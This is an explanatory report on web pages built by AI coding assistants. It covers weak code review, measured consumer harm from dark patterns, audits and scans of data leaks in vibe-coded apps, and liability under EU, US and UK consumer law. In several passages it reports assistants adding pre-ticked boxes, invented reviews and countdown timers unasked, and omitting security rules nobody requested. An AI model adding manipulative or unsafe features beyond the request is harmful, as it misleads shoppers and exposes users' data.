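Developers give further reasons for shallow review. For *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) collected blog posts, articles and Reddit threads about code review, used a language model to label a sample of 3,100, and built a theory from the labels by hand. The data are opinions, and the researchers say their proposed theory still needs testing. They also warn that enthusiasts and companies with something to sell are overrepresented. Some of the posts may also be AI-written.

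One cause people describe is lost intent. A reviewer can ask a colleague why their code does something, but when an agent wrote the code, perhaps no person ever had a reason, and the reviewer has to reconstruct one. Whether to accept a pre-ticked newsletter box depends on why it is there. A colleague might answer that marketing wanted it, which would at least start a discussion. If the developer only asked an agent for "a checkout form", nobody chose to tick the box, but a busy reviewer may assume that somebody did.

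Another reason is review fatigue. Agents can produce code faster than people can read it, so developers spend more of their day reviewing and, by many accounts, enjoy the work less. One wrote that a few hours of reading AI code left them "more drained" than twice as long spent writing code. Agarwal and colleagues propose that a heavy load makes reviewers skim because they have less time for each change and begin to care less. Fatigue differs from complacency in that a tired reviewer may expect faults and still not look for them.

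A polished appearance makes both problems worse, according to the same sources. Generated code tends to be tidy and conventional, and several developers said this makes reviewers less wary. Generated pages probably have a similar effect.

Records of actual reviews give mixed evidence on whether people grow more careless over time. Agarwal and colleagues also examined public projects on GitHub, and found that the share of merged agent-written pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, close to the rate for human-written ones. But they cite a study by Yu and colleagues in which individual reviewers approved more and commented less over time. These findings could both be true if more pull requests are reviewed but each review is shallower. Agarwal and colleagues also warn that some of these trends reverse depending on whether the developer who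 started the agent counts as a reviewer.

### A page that works

These causes all apply to any fault. Deceptive designs are harder to catch mainly because the page works, so ordinary tests pass, as Participant 1008's tests did despite the security flaw. A test that fails when a newsletter box starts out ticked would be easy to write, but the person writing it would first have to think of the box as a problem.

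The fault can be as small as the one word that ticks the newsletter box, and missing elements are even harder to spot. If the assistant builds a cart without a remove button, no line in the diff shows that the button is missing, so the reviewer has nothing to click on or question. Such omissions were common in Chen and colleagues' 2025 audit. They resemble the unannounced events in the flight simulator, which no form of training helped students catch, though the students had a visible cue, a gauge in the red.

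Builders may also miss manipulative designs because the designs are familiar. Countdown timers and low-stock warnings have been common in web shops for years, so a page that has them can look more professional to a builder than one that doesn't. The builder also sees the page as a seller who wants people to buy, which may be why so few participants in the shoe shop experiment objected to the manipulative designs in their pages.

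Some deceptive designs should be easier to find than security flaws because they are visible on the screen. A shop owner can notice a review from a customer who doesn't exist without reading any code. The owner may still not recognise it as a problem, and no experiment cited here has tested how often developers recognise such designs as problems when reviewing someone else's page.

### Was this ever the reviewer's job?

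Code review may never have stopped manipulative designs. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) traces the history of code review from the 1940s onwards and lists its purposes as finding defects, enforcing coding standards, mentoring junior colleagues and spreading knowledge of how the software fits together. The list does not include protecting visitors from manipulation. In a traditional company, a designer or manager would decide whether a newsletter box was ticked by default, and the reviewer would check that the code matched the decision.

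On this view, code review never protected consumers from manipulative designs, so AI has not weakened that protection. The 2019 crawl of shopping websites supports this argument, since the deceptive designs it found were live long before AI agents wrote pull requests. Many of those shops presumably had reviewers, who either didn't notice the designs or didn't think it was their place to object.

An AI assistant can add a manipulative design to a page without anyone having decided to use it. When a designer specified a pre-ticked box, at least one person had thought about it, and others could ask that person to justify it. When an assistant adds the box unasked, the reviewer may be the first person able to notice that there was a choice. If the reviewer assumes that someone else chose the box, nobody decides whether it should be there. In a large company, designers and lawyers may still look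 at the finished page, but a person building an online shop alone is the designer, manager and reviewer.

Kamalı and colleagues write that human reviewers in the traditional role still judged what automation could not, including whether a change met its requirements and what effects it would have downstream. A company could have reviewers consider effects on customers too, but they would need to know that this was now part of their job.

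### How many designs get through

A simple formula shows why the ability to recognise a deceptive design matters as much as the habit of reviewing:

Escaped designs = N × p × (1 − r × d)

N is the number of generated components, p is the share that contain a deceptive design, r is the share that somebody reviews, and d is the chance that a reviewer recognises the design as deceptive. So r × d is the chance that a given deceptive design is both reviewed and recognised. The formula assumes that reviewers fix whatever they recognise, and it counts each affected component as one design.

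At Chen and colleagues' figure of 52.5% for requests that state no interest, 100 components would include 52.5 affected ones on average. If people review half of the components (r = 0.5) and recognise one in five of the deceptive designs they review (d = 0.2), then 52.5 × (1 − 0.1), or about 47, affected components would escape notice. These values of r and d are illustrative, not measured.

| Share reviewed (r) | Chance of recognition (d) | Designs that escape, out of 52.5 |
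|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 47.25 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 42 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 31.5 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 10.5 |

Reviewing every component instead of half of them would stop only about five more designs. Doubling d would have the same effect, since the formula multiplies d by r. But r cannot go above 1, so a team that already reviews half its components can at most double it, while d could in principle grow fivefold.

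A second reviewer would help if the two reviewers judged independently. If they both reviewed everything and d were still 0.2, the chance that at least one of them would recognise a given design would be 36%, and they would miss about 34 designs. But if both developers regard a ticked box as normal, their judgements are not independent and the second review adds nothing.

A stricter definition of deception would lower p, so fewer deceptive designs would get through. But if r and d stayed the same, 90% of the designs that still counted as deceptive would get through in the first row of the table. In practice, d would change too. A reviewer is more likely to object to an invented customer than to a missing notice about future charges, so d varies widely between designs, which a single value doesn't show.

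## What harm has reached consumers?

Experiments have measured how often deceptive designs make people sign up for things they would otherwise refuse. Apps built with AI have exposed real people's data, including passport numbers and patients' conversations. But nobody appears to have documented a case where a customer of a live site lost something because of a deceptive design that an AI assistant added without being asked.

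### What deceptive designs do to people

Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021), in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, ran two large experiments with representative samples of American consumers. In the first, they offered a data protection and identity theft plan to people who thought they were taking a survey. One group could just accept or decline. A second group saw a mild deceptive design, which recommended accepting, gave no direct way to refuse on the first screen, and asked people who still wanted to decline to give a reason. A third group saw an aggressive design, which added screens of information that people had to sit through and a confusingly worded final question.

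Participants in this research believed their own money was at stake, according to *Dark Patterns*, a University of Chicago Law School article about the work. The researchers never charged anyone and explained the deception at the end. Strahilevitz later presented the results to the California Privacy Protection Agency (2022).

| Version of the offer | Accepted | Accepted, counting people who quit as refusing |
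|---|---|---|
| Plain choice | 11% | 11% |
| Mild deceptive design | 26% | 25% |
| Aggressive deceptive design | 42% | 37% |

The mild design more than doubled sign-ups, and the aggressive one nearly quadrupled them. Judging by the last column, around a tenth of the people who saw the aggressive version quit the survey. That version also made people angry, which the mild one did not. This is bad for customers because a shop that uses mild designs may hear few complaints about them.

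Not everyone in the 26% was a victim, since some people wanted the plan anyway, as the control group shows, and some of the others may have been happy with it. The experiment also can't show how many people would have cancelled before the first payment. For a rough idea of the money involved, suppose 1,000 people see such an offer at $5 a month. The mild design would bring in about 150 extra subscribers, who would pay a total of $750 a month until they noticed. The price is invented, but Luguri and Strahilevitz found that with deceptive designs, price made no real difference to how many people accepted.

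People with less education were more susceptible to the mild design than people with more. If they also tend to have less money, the same unwanted charge hurts them more.

The second experiment compared individual tricks. Hiding information, asking trick questions and making refusal difficult increased sign-ups most. Loaded language and claims about what other people were doing worked moderately well, while messages telling people to act now did not increase sign-ups. Countdown timers and limited-time offers are among the most recognisable designs that AI models add to shop pages, but they may do less damage than omissions, such as failing to mention the charges that follow a free first month. However, a deadline may work better on someone who already wants a pair of shoes than on someone who has just been offered identity theft protection in a survey.

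Sign-up rates also don't measure all of the harm. A person who gets through five screens to cancel a membership avoids the charge but still loses time, and would count as a success in an experiment like this one. Loss of privacy is even harder to put a price on. Someone who leaves a newsletter box ticked pays nothing, but may never find out which companies received their address.

### Looking for a live case

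No published field audit, consumer complaint or enforcement case appears to trace a deceptive design on a live site to an AI assistant that added it unasked. The closest cases involve fraud. Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026) reports that RedAccess, an Israeli cybersecurity firm, found phishing sites built with the app builder Lovable that impersonated Bank of America, FedEx, Trader Joe's and McDonald's. Lovable said it had begun to review and remove them. The people who built these sites presumably used Lovable to deceive people on purpose, which is a different problem from a shop owner publishing a deceptive design without noticing it.

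The lack of a documented case is weak evidence that there is no harm, because hardly anyone has looked in a way that could find it. A customer who complains about an unwanted subscription can describe the charge but doesn't know whether a person or an AI wrote the form. The company might know, but it has no reason to disclose it.

Researchers can find AI-built sites by looking for traces that coding tools leave behind. For example, Claude Code creates a configuration folder with a recognisable name, and Lovable adds its name as the author in a page's HTML. Deng, Fan and Meng (2026), in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, searched for such traces on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They kept projects that an AI had started and in which AI had made at least 90% of the recorded changes and written at least 90% of the lines. This left 9,041 applications,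 including 984 web applications with a working public address.

Deng and colleagues looked for security flaws, but someone could check the same 984 sites for pre-ticked boxes and missing cancel buttons. That study would be useful, even though it would miss most commercial shops, which rarely publish their code.

A project's files don't usually include everything the owner typed, so they may not show whether a countdown timer was the owner's idea or the assistant's. Deng and colleagues had the same difficulty with security. They traced only nine of 1,186 vulnerabilities to an insecure instruction from the user, but explained that they could see such an instruction only when someone had left it in the project. To find out who wanted the timer, outside researchers would need the conversation, which the app-building platforms have.

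### What would have been there anyway

Even a proven case would not show how much harm AI has added, because *Dark Patterns at Scale* found deceptive designs on 11.1% of shopping websites back in 2019. If a shop owner would otherwise have installed a template with the same pre-ticked newsletter box, the AI has made no difference to that shop's customers.

The comparison can be written as a formula:

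Added deceptive shops = A × (g − h) + B × g

A is the number of AI-built shops that would have existed without AI, and B is the number that exist only because AI made them cheap or easy to build. The share of all AI-built shops with a deceptive design is g, and the share of the first group that would have had one if people had built them without AI is h.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 700 of 1,000 AI-built shops would have existed anyway, that 50% of all AI-built shops are deceptive (g), and that 40% of the 700 would have been deceptive if built without AI (h). There would be 500 deceptive shops, but AI would have added only 220 of them (70 among the 700 and 150 among the other 300). If templates were worse than AI and h were 60%, AI would have reduced the number of deceptive shops among the 700 by 70, and the total added would fall to 80. A count of deceptive AI-built sites would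 therefore overstate the effect of AI, and the people who would never have opened a shop otherwise can matter more than the difference between a model and a human designer.

The formula counts shops, but harm depends on how many customers they have. Many new sites have hardly any visitors. The others take some of their customers from older shops, which may have been just as manipulative. For both reasons, the added harm is smaller than the number of shops suggests.

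None of the four quantities is known. The laboratory audits measured components rather than whole shops, so they do not give g, and the 2019 crawl gives only a lower limit for the share among older sites. Most figures for volume come from companies. Lovable reports 1.2 million new projects a week, according to Cybernews' *Apps built on Lovable AI expose passport details and 200,000 chat messages*, but many of these will be experiments that nobody else opens. In Deng and colleagues' collection, about 11% of the applications had a working public address, even after the researchers had filtered out the smallest projects.

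The biggest change may turn out to be in who builds the sites. A company that sells a checkout template to thousands of shops can fix them all with one update, and a regulator has only one company to contact. Generated pages differ from each other, so each owner has to find and fix the problems in their own. A model's maker can change the code it generates in future, but not the pages people have already published.

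### How a generated app leaks its users' data

Security failures are much better documented. They reach the public in the same way, when someone asks for an app, sees that it works and publishes it. Most of the known cases involve a missing database rule.

An app made with Lovable usually stores its data with Supabase, a company that hosts databases. When someone opens the app, the code in their browser sends a query to the database along with a key that anyone can read in the page. The key is supposed to be public, so it protects nothing. The protection comes from row-level security, a set of rules in the database about which rows each visitor may see. For a table of users, it can take two statements:

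```sql
alter table users enable row level security;

create policy "Read own row" on users
  for select using (auth.uid() = id);
```

The first statement blocks ordinary visitors from the table. The second lets logged-in users read the row that contains their own identifier. If both are missing, the database returns every row to anyone who edits the query. The app looks the same with or without them, because its own pages request only the correct row.

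Matt Palmer, who worked for Lovable's competitor Replit, found this problem on 20 March 2025 in Linkable, a Lovable-built site that turned LinkedIn profiles into personal web pages. According to *statement on CVE 2025 48757* (2025), a first-hand account of the discovery, changing one query gave access to everything in the site's table of users. Albergotti (2025) reported in Semafor's *The hottest new vibe coding startup may be a sitting duck* that Palmer could see the email addresses of about 500 people. The first-hand account states that Lovable denied the problem on X, then deleted its posts and the site, which later came back with a $2 fee.

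Palmer and a colleague then scanned 1,645 apps from Lovable's showcase, which would be expected to contain the better projects. In 170 of them, anyone could read information about users, including names, email addresses and financial details. Some also exposed secret keys that would have let a stranger run up charges on the builder's account with an AI service. Palmer's employer stood to gain from the story, but Lovable did not dispute the finding when Albergotti's article appeared, and said it was "not yet where we want to be in terms of security". The flaw now has an official record with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10.

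The scan showed that the rules were missing or inadequate, which explains the leaks. It could not show whether the builders had looked at their database settings. It is reasonable to infer that they hadn't, but they could also have looked without knowing which rules should be there.

In a case from February 2026, tech entrepreneur Taimur Khan found 16 vulnerabilities, six of them critical, in an education app that Lovable had featured. The worst was a reversed condition that refused access to logged-in users and gave it to everyone else. The Next Web's *Lovable left thousands of projects exposed for 48 days* reports that 18,697 user records were exposed, including 4,538 student accounts. Anyone could also have deleted accounts or submitted grades. A careful tester would probably have noticed that logging in blocked access, so missing review is more plausible here than in the Linkable case.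 Still, Khan said only that the bug "might have slipped through AI code generation without proper review", as quoted in TechRadar's *Lovable accused of hosting malware-ridden apps exposing thousands of users*.

The Next Web also reports that Moltbook, a vibe-coded social network, was breached in January 2026, within three days of its launch. A Supabase database without row-level security exposed 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million API tokens, which let software act on behalf of an account. Here too, the missing row-level security explains the breach, but it is an inference that nobody checked for it.

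### RedAccess and Crissy Field

The largest scans came from two security firms, which have a commercial interest in finding problems. One of them, RedAccess, looked at sites made with Lovable, Replit, Base44 and Netlify. News reports based on WIRED's story of 7 May 2026 agree that about 5,000 apps had almost no access control. Futurism reports that 40% exposed sensitive data, and PPC Land's *vibe coded apps are exposing corporate and personal data* specifies that this is close to 2,000 of the 5,000.

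Axios instead reports that RedAccess found 380,000 publicly accessible "assets", about 5,000 of which contained sensitive corporate data. If WIRED's version is right, fewer than half of those 5,000 did. The 40% of apps that leaked private information is best read as a share of apps that were already unprotected, not of all AI-built apps.

The individual cases are easier to trust than the totals because Axios checked several itself. It saw complete customer service conversations from a British cabinet supplier, internal financial information from a Brazilian bank and details of clinical trials across the UK. RedAccess told Axios it had also found conversations with patients at a children's long-term care facility and summaries of doctor-patient conversations at a hospital. Some of the apps Axios had viewed were offline by the time it published.

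Dor Zvi, who runs RedAccess, told WIRED that employees create and use such apps without "any development cycle or any security check". That may well be true, but a scan from outside that finds an open app can't show what happened in the company before someone published it.

Crissy Field, a German firm, searched a web archive for Lovable projects and found 159,041, of which 34,545 used Supabase. According to Cybernews, 24,664 of those (71%) returned database records to visitors who had not logged in. Such records can be public by design, like a restaurant's menu or a shop's product list, so 71% is not a leak rate. The 7,403 sites with email addresses anyone could read are a better indication of leaks, although some of these may be ordinary contact addresses. Clearer cases include a service provider that exposed more than 1,000 passport records, with nationalities and expiry dates, and a lifestyle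 forum that exposed over 200,000 chat messages and 80,000 user profiles.

The scans produce very different percentages.

| Scan | What it found | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Palmer and a colleague | 170 of 1,645 showcased Lovable apps exposed users' information | 10.3% |
| RedAccess | Close to 2,000 of about 380,000 public assets exposed private data | 0.5% |
| Crissy Field | 7,403 of 34,545 Lovable projects on Supabase had readable email addresses | 21.4% |

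The scans' results probably differ mostly because they used different denominators. RedAccess's 380,000 assets must include many simple pages that hold no personal data, while Crissy Field's 34,545 projects all had a database. Dividing by all 159,041 Lovable projects would lower Crissy Field's share to 4.7%. The higher figures are more relevant to someone who gives their details to an app with user accounts, because an app without a database has none of their data to leak.

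The scans show that a stranger could have read the exposed records, but not whether anyone with bad intentions did. The people whose data was exposed may never find out either.

### An audit of 200 live applications

Outside scans find only what an app exposes to visitors. Deng and colleagues could also read the code, because the projects in their collection were open source. They drew 200 at random from the 984 live web applications and had two AI agents audit each one twice, following different security guidelines. This produced 11,150 reports, many of them duplicates or false alarms. An AI agent tested the remaining reports with harmless probes. Two of the researchers then separately examined each report that was left and counted it only if both judged that an attacker could exploit the flaw.

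The researchers found 1,186 vulnerabilities in the 200 applications, and 182 of the applications (91%) had at least one. They rated about two-thirds of the vulnerabilities as high or critical severity. In 64% of the applications, someone could see or do things they shouldn't have been able to. Just over half of the vulnerabilities were in server code, but 36% were in front-end code, so a page that looks perfect can still run unsafe code in the browser.

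One log-in page asked for an email address and a password but never checked the password. A comment in the code read, "TODO: Add password verification here when password field is added to users table." In another application, a healthcare provider's platform, the researchers found a large amount of exposed customer information and a flaw that would have given an attacker full control of the server.

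*Vibe Coding in Practice* (2025), a paper on technical debt that shares its main title with Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe's study of first-hand accounts, ran an AI-based scanner on seven early-stage products. It found weaknesses such as missing log-in checks and passwords and keys written into the code. These results agree with the larger audit but add little to it, because the paper covers so few products and relies on one scanner.

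The 91% figure convincingly describes these applications, but it does not show that AI made them worse, because Deng and colleagues did not audit comparable applications written without AI. They print industry figures beside their own, including a 3.74% rate of access control problems, compared with 64% in their audit. The two sets of figures come from different kinds of software and different methods, and the researchers warn against comparing them directly. A fair test would run the same audit on small applications that amateurs and freelancers wrote without AI. Jost and colleagues ran the closest experiment so far and found no significant effect of AI on security, but they tested paid developers.

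Some widely repeated numbers deserve more suspicion. The Next Web reports that 91.5% of more than 200 vibe-coded applications had a vulnerability "traceable to AI hallucination", meaning that the model had made something up. But Deng and colleagues traced only 13 of their 1,186 vulnerabilities to hallucination. Far more of them, 658, arose because the agent didn't apply a security rule that the user hadn't mentioned.

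Generated shop pages can lack a close button or a price for much the same reason.

Deng and colleagues infer from the projects' speed that missing review caused the vulnerabilities. Half of the projects in their collection went from the first recorded change to the last in under nine days, often with bursts of activity that left little time for checking. Speed alone is weak evidence, because a builder can review a small project in an afternoon. Better evidence is that fifty of the vulnerabilities came from work that was marked in the code as temporary or incomplete and that nobody finished before release. Anyone who had read the log-in code would have seen the note about the password, so either nobody read it or somebody did and published the page anyway.

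### The platforms' reply

App-builder companies mostly say that whoever makes an app is responsible for its settings. A Lovable spokesperson told WIRED that the company provides the tools for building securely, but "how an app is configured is ultimately the creator's responsibility". Amjad Masad, who runs Replit, told Axios that users choose whether an app is public, and that it is "expected behavior" for public apps to be accessible. Base44 said the owners of two of the supposedly exposed apps had made them public on purpose. Several of the companies also complained that RedAccess had not given them the addresses they needed to investigate.

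They have a point, because an app builder often can't tell whether a list of names is a customer database or a concert programme, and the owner can. Lovable also offers a free security scan before publication, but the owner decides whether to act on the results.

The argument is weaker when the platform has already made the choice. RedAccess found that some of the tools made apps public unless the user changed a setting, much as a pre-ticked box signs a customer up for a newsletter unless they untick it. Zvi said that his mother uses Lovable and that he doubts she will think about "role-based access".

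Deng and colleagues' results also suggest that settings are a small part of the problem. They attributed 72 of the 1,186 vulnerabilities, or 6%, to a step the agent had left to the user, such as keeping a file of secrets out of a public project. Most of the others were in code the agent had written. The distinction is not always clear, since a missing database rule could count as either unfinished code or a bad setting, but a person who cannot program has little chance of noticing it in either case.

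The reply does not apply to one of Lovable's own incidents. In March 2026, a security researcher told the company that anyone with a free account could get the source code of other people's public projects, along with any database passwords written into it. The Next Web reports that Lovable fixed this for new projects but not for existing ones, and that the flaw had been open for 48 days when the researcher went public. One affected project belonged to a Danish nonprofit and held names, job titles and customer IDs from the payment company Stripe. The flaw was in Lovable's own service, so the nonprofit could not have fixed it by changing its settings. Lovable first called the exposure intentional, then blamed unclear documentation and the firm that handled its bug reports, and finally issued a partial apology. The passwords in the source code were a separate fault, which a review of the generated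 app could have caught.

### Pages that some visitors cannot use

Accessibility faults reach the public in the same way, but there is less evidence that they have harmed anyone. The inaccessible websites in Huq's study had no customers, and no audit cited here includes a count of the faults on live AI-built sites or accounts from disabled people who have used one.

Human work also compares less well with AI work on accessibility than on security. WebAIM, which runs an automated check on a million popular home pages every year, has long found accessibility faults on the great majority of them. An assistant that writes inaccessible pages is probably repeating a problem that was already common on the web. If so, the added harm comes mainly from the number of new sites, and from owners who don't know that a blind customer's software reads the labels in the code aloud.

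An accessibility fault can also make a deceptive design worse. Most customers take a moment to find a pale grey "No thanks" link under a bright "Subscribe" button, but a customer with poor eyesight may not find it at all. If the close button has no label, a screen reader user may not know that they can leave.

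## Who is legally responsible for a deceptive page that an AI wrote?

The business that publishes the page is usually responsible, even if its owner did not know what was on it. Under consumer law in the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom, a page can be illegal because of its likely effect on customers, and what the owner knew mainly affects the penalty. The company whose AI wrote the page is much harder to hold liable.

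Suppose someone who sells candles asks an AI app builder for an online shop, checks that a payment goes through and publishes the result. The product page shows reviews from invented customers and a countdown that restarts whenever a visitor reloads the page. At the checkout, a box that adds a candle subscription for €12 a month is already ticked. The owner did not notice any of this. None of the court decisions described below concerned an AI-written web page, so applying them to the candle shop is an inference.

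### Intent under EU consumer law

The main EU law here is the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005. It bans misleading statements, misleading omissions and aggressive selling, and it has a blacklist of practices that are always unfair. Deceptive Design's *Legislation in the European Union* explains that a design can break these rules even without proof that it was intentional. The law firm Wiggin (2022) reports that the European Commission takes the same position in its guidance on the directive.

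Even a careful business can break the ban on misleading customers. Team4 Travel, an Austrian travel agency, advertised that certain hotels were available only through it on certain dates. It trusted the hotels, which had promised this in their contracts, much as the candle seller trusted the app builder. But the hotels also gave rooms to a competitor, which sued the agency. The EU's Court of Justice decided that a practice that misleads consumers is unfair even if the business showed professional diligence (European Sources Online, *Judgment in Case C-435/11. CHS Tour Services GmbH v Team4 Travel GmbH*, 2013).

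The CJEU took the same line in *UPC Magyarorszag* (2015), in which a Hungarian cable company gave a departing subscriber incorrect information and he briefly ended up paying two providers. Mondaq's *Issue relating to single consumer triggers finding of misleading commercial practice* lists what the court considered irrelevant, including that the company had not meant to mislead him and that the mistake affected only one person. The court also repeated the point about diligence, in a paragraph quoted in IPPT's *Communication of erroneous information to only one single consumer is misleading commercial*.

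Care does matter for designs that are not misleading, aggressive or on the blacklist. These are unfair only if they distort customers' decisions and fall short of professional diligence. The Legal 500's *The EU Draft Digital Fairness Act* (2026) describes professional diligence as the special skill and care one can reasonably expect of a trader, in line with honest market practice or good faith. A very prominent buy button might be one of these designs. The owner could argue that hardly any small shop reads its generated code, but a common habit is not necessarily an honest market practice. A court might expect the owner at least to click through the pages.

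The case against the candle page doesn't depend on that argument, because the blacklist bans false claims that an offer will last only a very short time, made to push customers into deciding at once. It also bans submitting or commissioning false reviews "in order to promote products". Even if the owner denied that purpose, the invented praise would still be false information, and the general ban on misleading customers doesn't require that purpose.

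### The ticked box

The Consumer Rights Directive entitles a customer to a refund if a shop charges for an extra because the customer did not reject a default, such as a ticked box. The candle subscription looks like such an extra. If the owner argued that it was a separate contract, the directive would still not bind the customer to it unless the order button made the duty to pay clear.

A free newsletter mainly raises privacy questions. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), consent requires a clear action, and the regulation's introductory text rules out pre-ticked boxes. The Court of Justice confirmed this in 2019 in Planet49, a case about a pre-ticked box for advertising cookies on a German promotional lottery's website. The business must also be able to prove consent, which a shop with a pre-ticked box cannot do.

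EU privacy rules make an exception for existing customers, whom a shop can email about similar products without prior consent if they can easily refuse, both when it collects the address and in every message. A pre-ticked newsletter box at the checkout could therefore be lawful if customers can clearly see it, even though the tick does not count as consent. The exception would not cover offers from other companies.

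### Platforms and the proposed Digital Fairness Act

Article 25 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's best-known ban on deceptive design, does not cover the candle shop. It applies only to online platforms such as marketplaces and social networks, which store and publish material from their users, and not to a shop that sells its own goods. Article 25 also excludes practices that the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive or the GDPR already covers, as EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) points out.

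The European Commission proposed the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) on 11 November. The act would replace the 2005 directive but keep its substance, and Article 10 would extend a ban on deceptive or manipulative design to every trader with an online interface. It is not yet law. On 4 December, Kennedy van der Laan's *European Commission Publishes Proposal For The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) still described it as awaiting the EU's legislative procedure, and Jones Day's *European Commission Proposes Digital Fairness Act To Update EU Consumer Protection Law* (2026) reports that there is no timetable. The rules would apply 12 months after the act enters into force.

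The proposal would add ten deceptive designs to the blacklist. According to The Legal 500's summary, they include false claims about a product's availability or popularity, and pre-ticked boxes that commit customers to paying for extra products. The candle seller would get a clearer list of what to avoid, but most of their page is already illegal.

New deceptive designs would be easier to ban, because the Commission could add them to the list without a new law. This could matter if AI models start inventing them. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (2026), Sibony, Esposito and colleagues welcome this power and want it to cover the whole blacklist, including practices outside digital markets. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog cautions that a new outright ban could count as an essential part of a law, which EU treaties reserve for the legislature.

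Under Article 34 of the proposal, a court or regulator could also require a business to provide evidence of how a practice was designed, how it works and how it affects customers, and a refusal could count against the business, according to The Legal 500's *Dark Patterns, Free Trials And Cancel Buttons* (2026). The candle seller's only evidence may be the conversation with the app builder. If it shows that the owner only asked for a checkout page, it would support the owner's account and might reduce a fine, but the page would still be unlawful.

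The Commission could fine a business up to 6% of its worldwide turnover, but only for infringements that harm consumers in at least two-thirds of member states, together containing two-thirds of the EU's population. Small traders would still have to follow the rules, and CIOtrends' *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act* reports that their size would matter only when an authority sets the penalty. Consumers, consumer organisations and competitors could also bring their own claims, as they can now.

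Enforcement seems weak in practice. More than 80% of popular shopping sites and apps contain manipulative tactics, which cost consumers an estimated €10.3 billion a year, according to Commission figures in TechCentral.ie's *EU unveils Digital Fairness Act to curb manipulative online sales tactics*. The Commission expects its proposals to bring savings of up to €13.7 billion a year, according to Cyprus Mail's *EU to ban misleading online sales tactics and subscription traps* (2026). Since existing law already bans many of these tactics, the 80% figure suggests that most businesses using them go unpunished. The candle seller is probably more likely to face refund requests or a letter from a competitor's lawyer than a large fine.

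### Product liability and the AI Act

The EU's new Product Liability Directive seems to offer a way to hold the AI company directly responsible. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, counts software and AI systems as products, and makes manufacturers liable for defects even if they were not careless.

But the directive covers only death and injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data that people do not use for professional purposes. Its introductory text states that purely financial losses and privacy violations do not create liability by themselves. A customer who is manipulated into paying an unwanted €12 charge has therefore not suffered the kind of damage the directive covers. A customer might have a claim if a defective app destroyed their family photographs.

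The AI Act bans AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, if significant harm results or is reasonably likely. A finished HTML page is not an AI system, because it only displays content written in advance. The coding assistant is an AI system, but the shop's customers never deal with it. The ban also covers the use of AI systems, so it could arguably apply to the shop's owner. However, the owner did not intend to manipulate customers, and a small monthly charge is unlikely to count as significant harm.

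The ban is more relevant to pages that a model changes for each visitor while they shop. Even then, consumer law may be the better tool. *Addictive design as an unfair commercial practice* argues that the 2005 directive is more useful than the AI Act or the Digital Services Act against designs that keep people hooked on a service.

### The United States

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive practices, and does not have to prove intent. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers who act reasonably and matters to their decision. The candle shop's reviews and countdown almost certainly meet that test.

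The FTC's rule on fake reviews, in force since October 2024, makes knowledge more important. A business may not write, create or sell a review by someone who does not exist, and this part of the rule does not mention knowledge. A business that only spreads a false testimonial breaks the rule if it knew or should have known that the testimonial was false. The candle seller's position could depend on whether a person who prompts an AI "creates" what it writes. The answer may not matter much, because the owner of a new shop should know that it has no customers to praise it.

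To obtain civil penalties under the rule, the FTC must also show that the business knew its conduct was deceptive and prohibited, or that the circumstances implied that it knew. The maximum penalty in 2025 was $53,088 per violation. An owner who never saw the reviews has a better argument about knowledge than about whether the page was deceptive, but never looking at one's own product page is a weak excuse.

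The subscription falls under the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010, which requires a seller to disclose the terms before taking payment details, obtain the customer's express informed consent before charging them and provide a simple way to stop the charges. In 2009, FTC staff advised businesses not to treat a pre-ticked box as evidence of consent. The agency later adopted a more detailed "click-to-cancel" rule that would have required cancelling to be as easy as signing up. A federal appeals court struck down the rule in July 2025 because the FTC had skipped a required economic analysis. The FTC has since taken steps towards a replacement, and the 2010 act still applies.

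In September 2025, Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle FTC accusations that it had signed people up for Prime without proper consent and made it hard to cancel. Of that, $1 billion was a civil penalty and $1.5 billion was for refunds to an estimated 35 million customers, or about $43 each. At the same rate, a candle shop with 300 unwilling subscribers would owe them about $12,900.

The Amazon case is only a rough guide. Amazon settled without admitting wrongdoing, and the FTC had accused Amazon executives of knowing about the problem and resisting changes. The candle seller knew nothing, which should help reduce the penalty but is a poor reason to keep customers' money.

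### The United Kingdom

In April 2025, the UK replaced its version of the EU directive with part of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, which takes much the same approach. The Act bans fake reviews and false claims that an offer is available only for a limited time. A business that publishes reviews must also take reasonable steps to keep fake ones off its site, so an owner who never checked would be in breach even if someone else had written them. Older regulations let customers recover payments for extras that a shop added through a pre-ticked box.

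This act poses a greater risk to small businesses than the EU's proposed fines do. The Competition and Markets Authority can now decide without going to court that a business has broken consumer law, and can fine it up to £300,000 or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The candle seller's fine would probably be far lower. Some practices can also lead to criminal charges. Traders who took all reasonable precautions have a defence, but it would be hard to claim for a page that nobody had checked.

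The act also sets new rules for subscriptions, including reminders before a renewal and easier ways to cancel. In 2025 the government postponed these rules until autumn 2026 at the earliest.

### Should the business carry the blame?

The customer's contract is with the shop, which receives the payment and can refund it or remove the page. The shop is also the only party the customer can easily identify. If ignorance were a complete defence, a business could avoid liability by not checking its own website.

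In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ruled against Air Canada after a chatbot on the airline's website misinformed a passenger about bereavement fares. The airline had suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal found the airline responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot. The passenger won because Air Canada had not taken reasonable care, so the ruling is less strict on companies than EU law would be.

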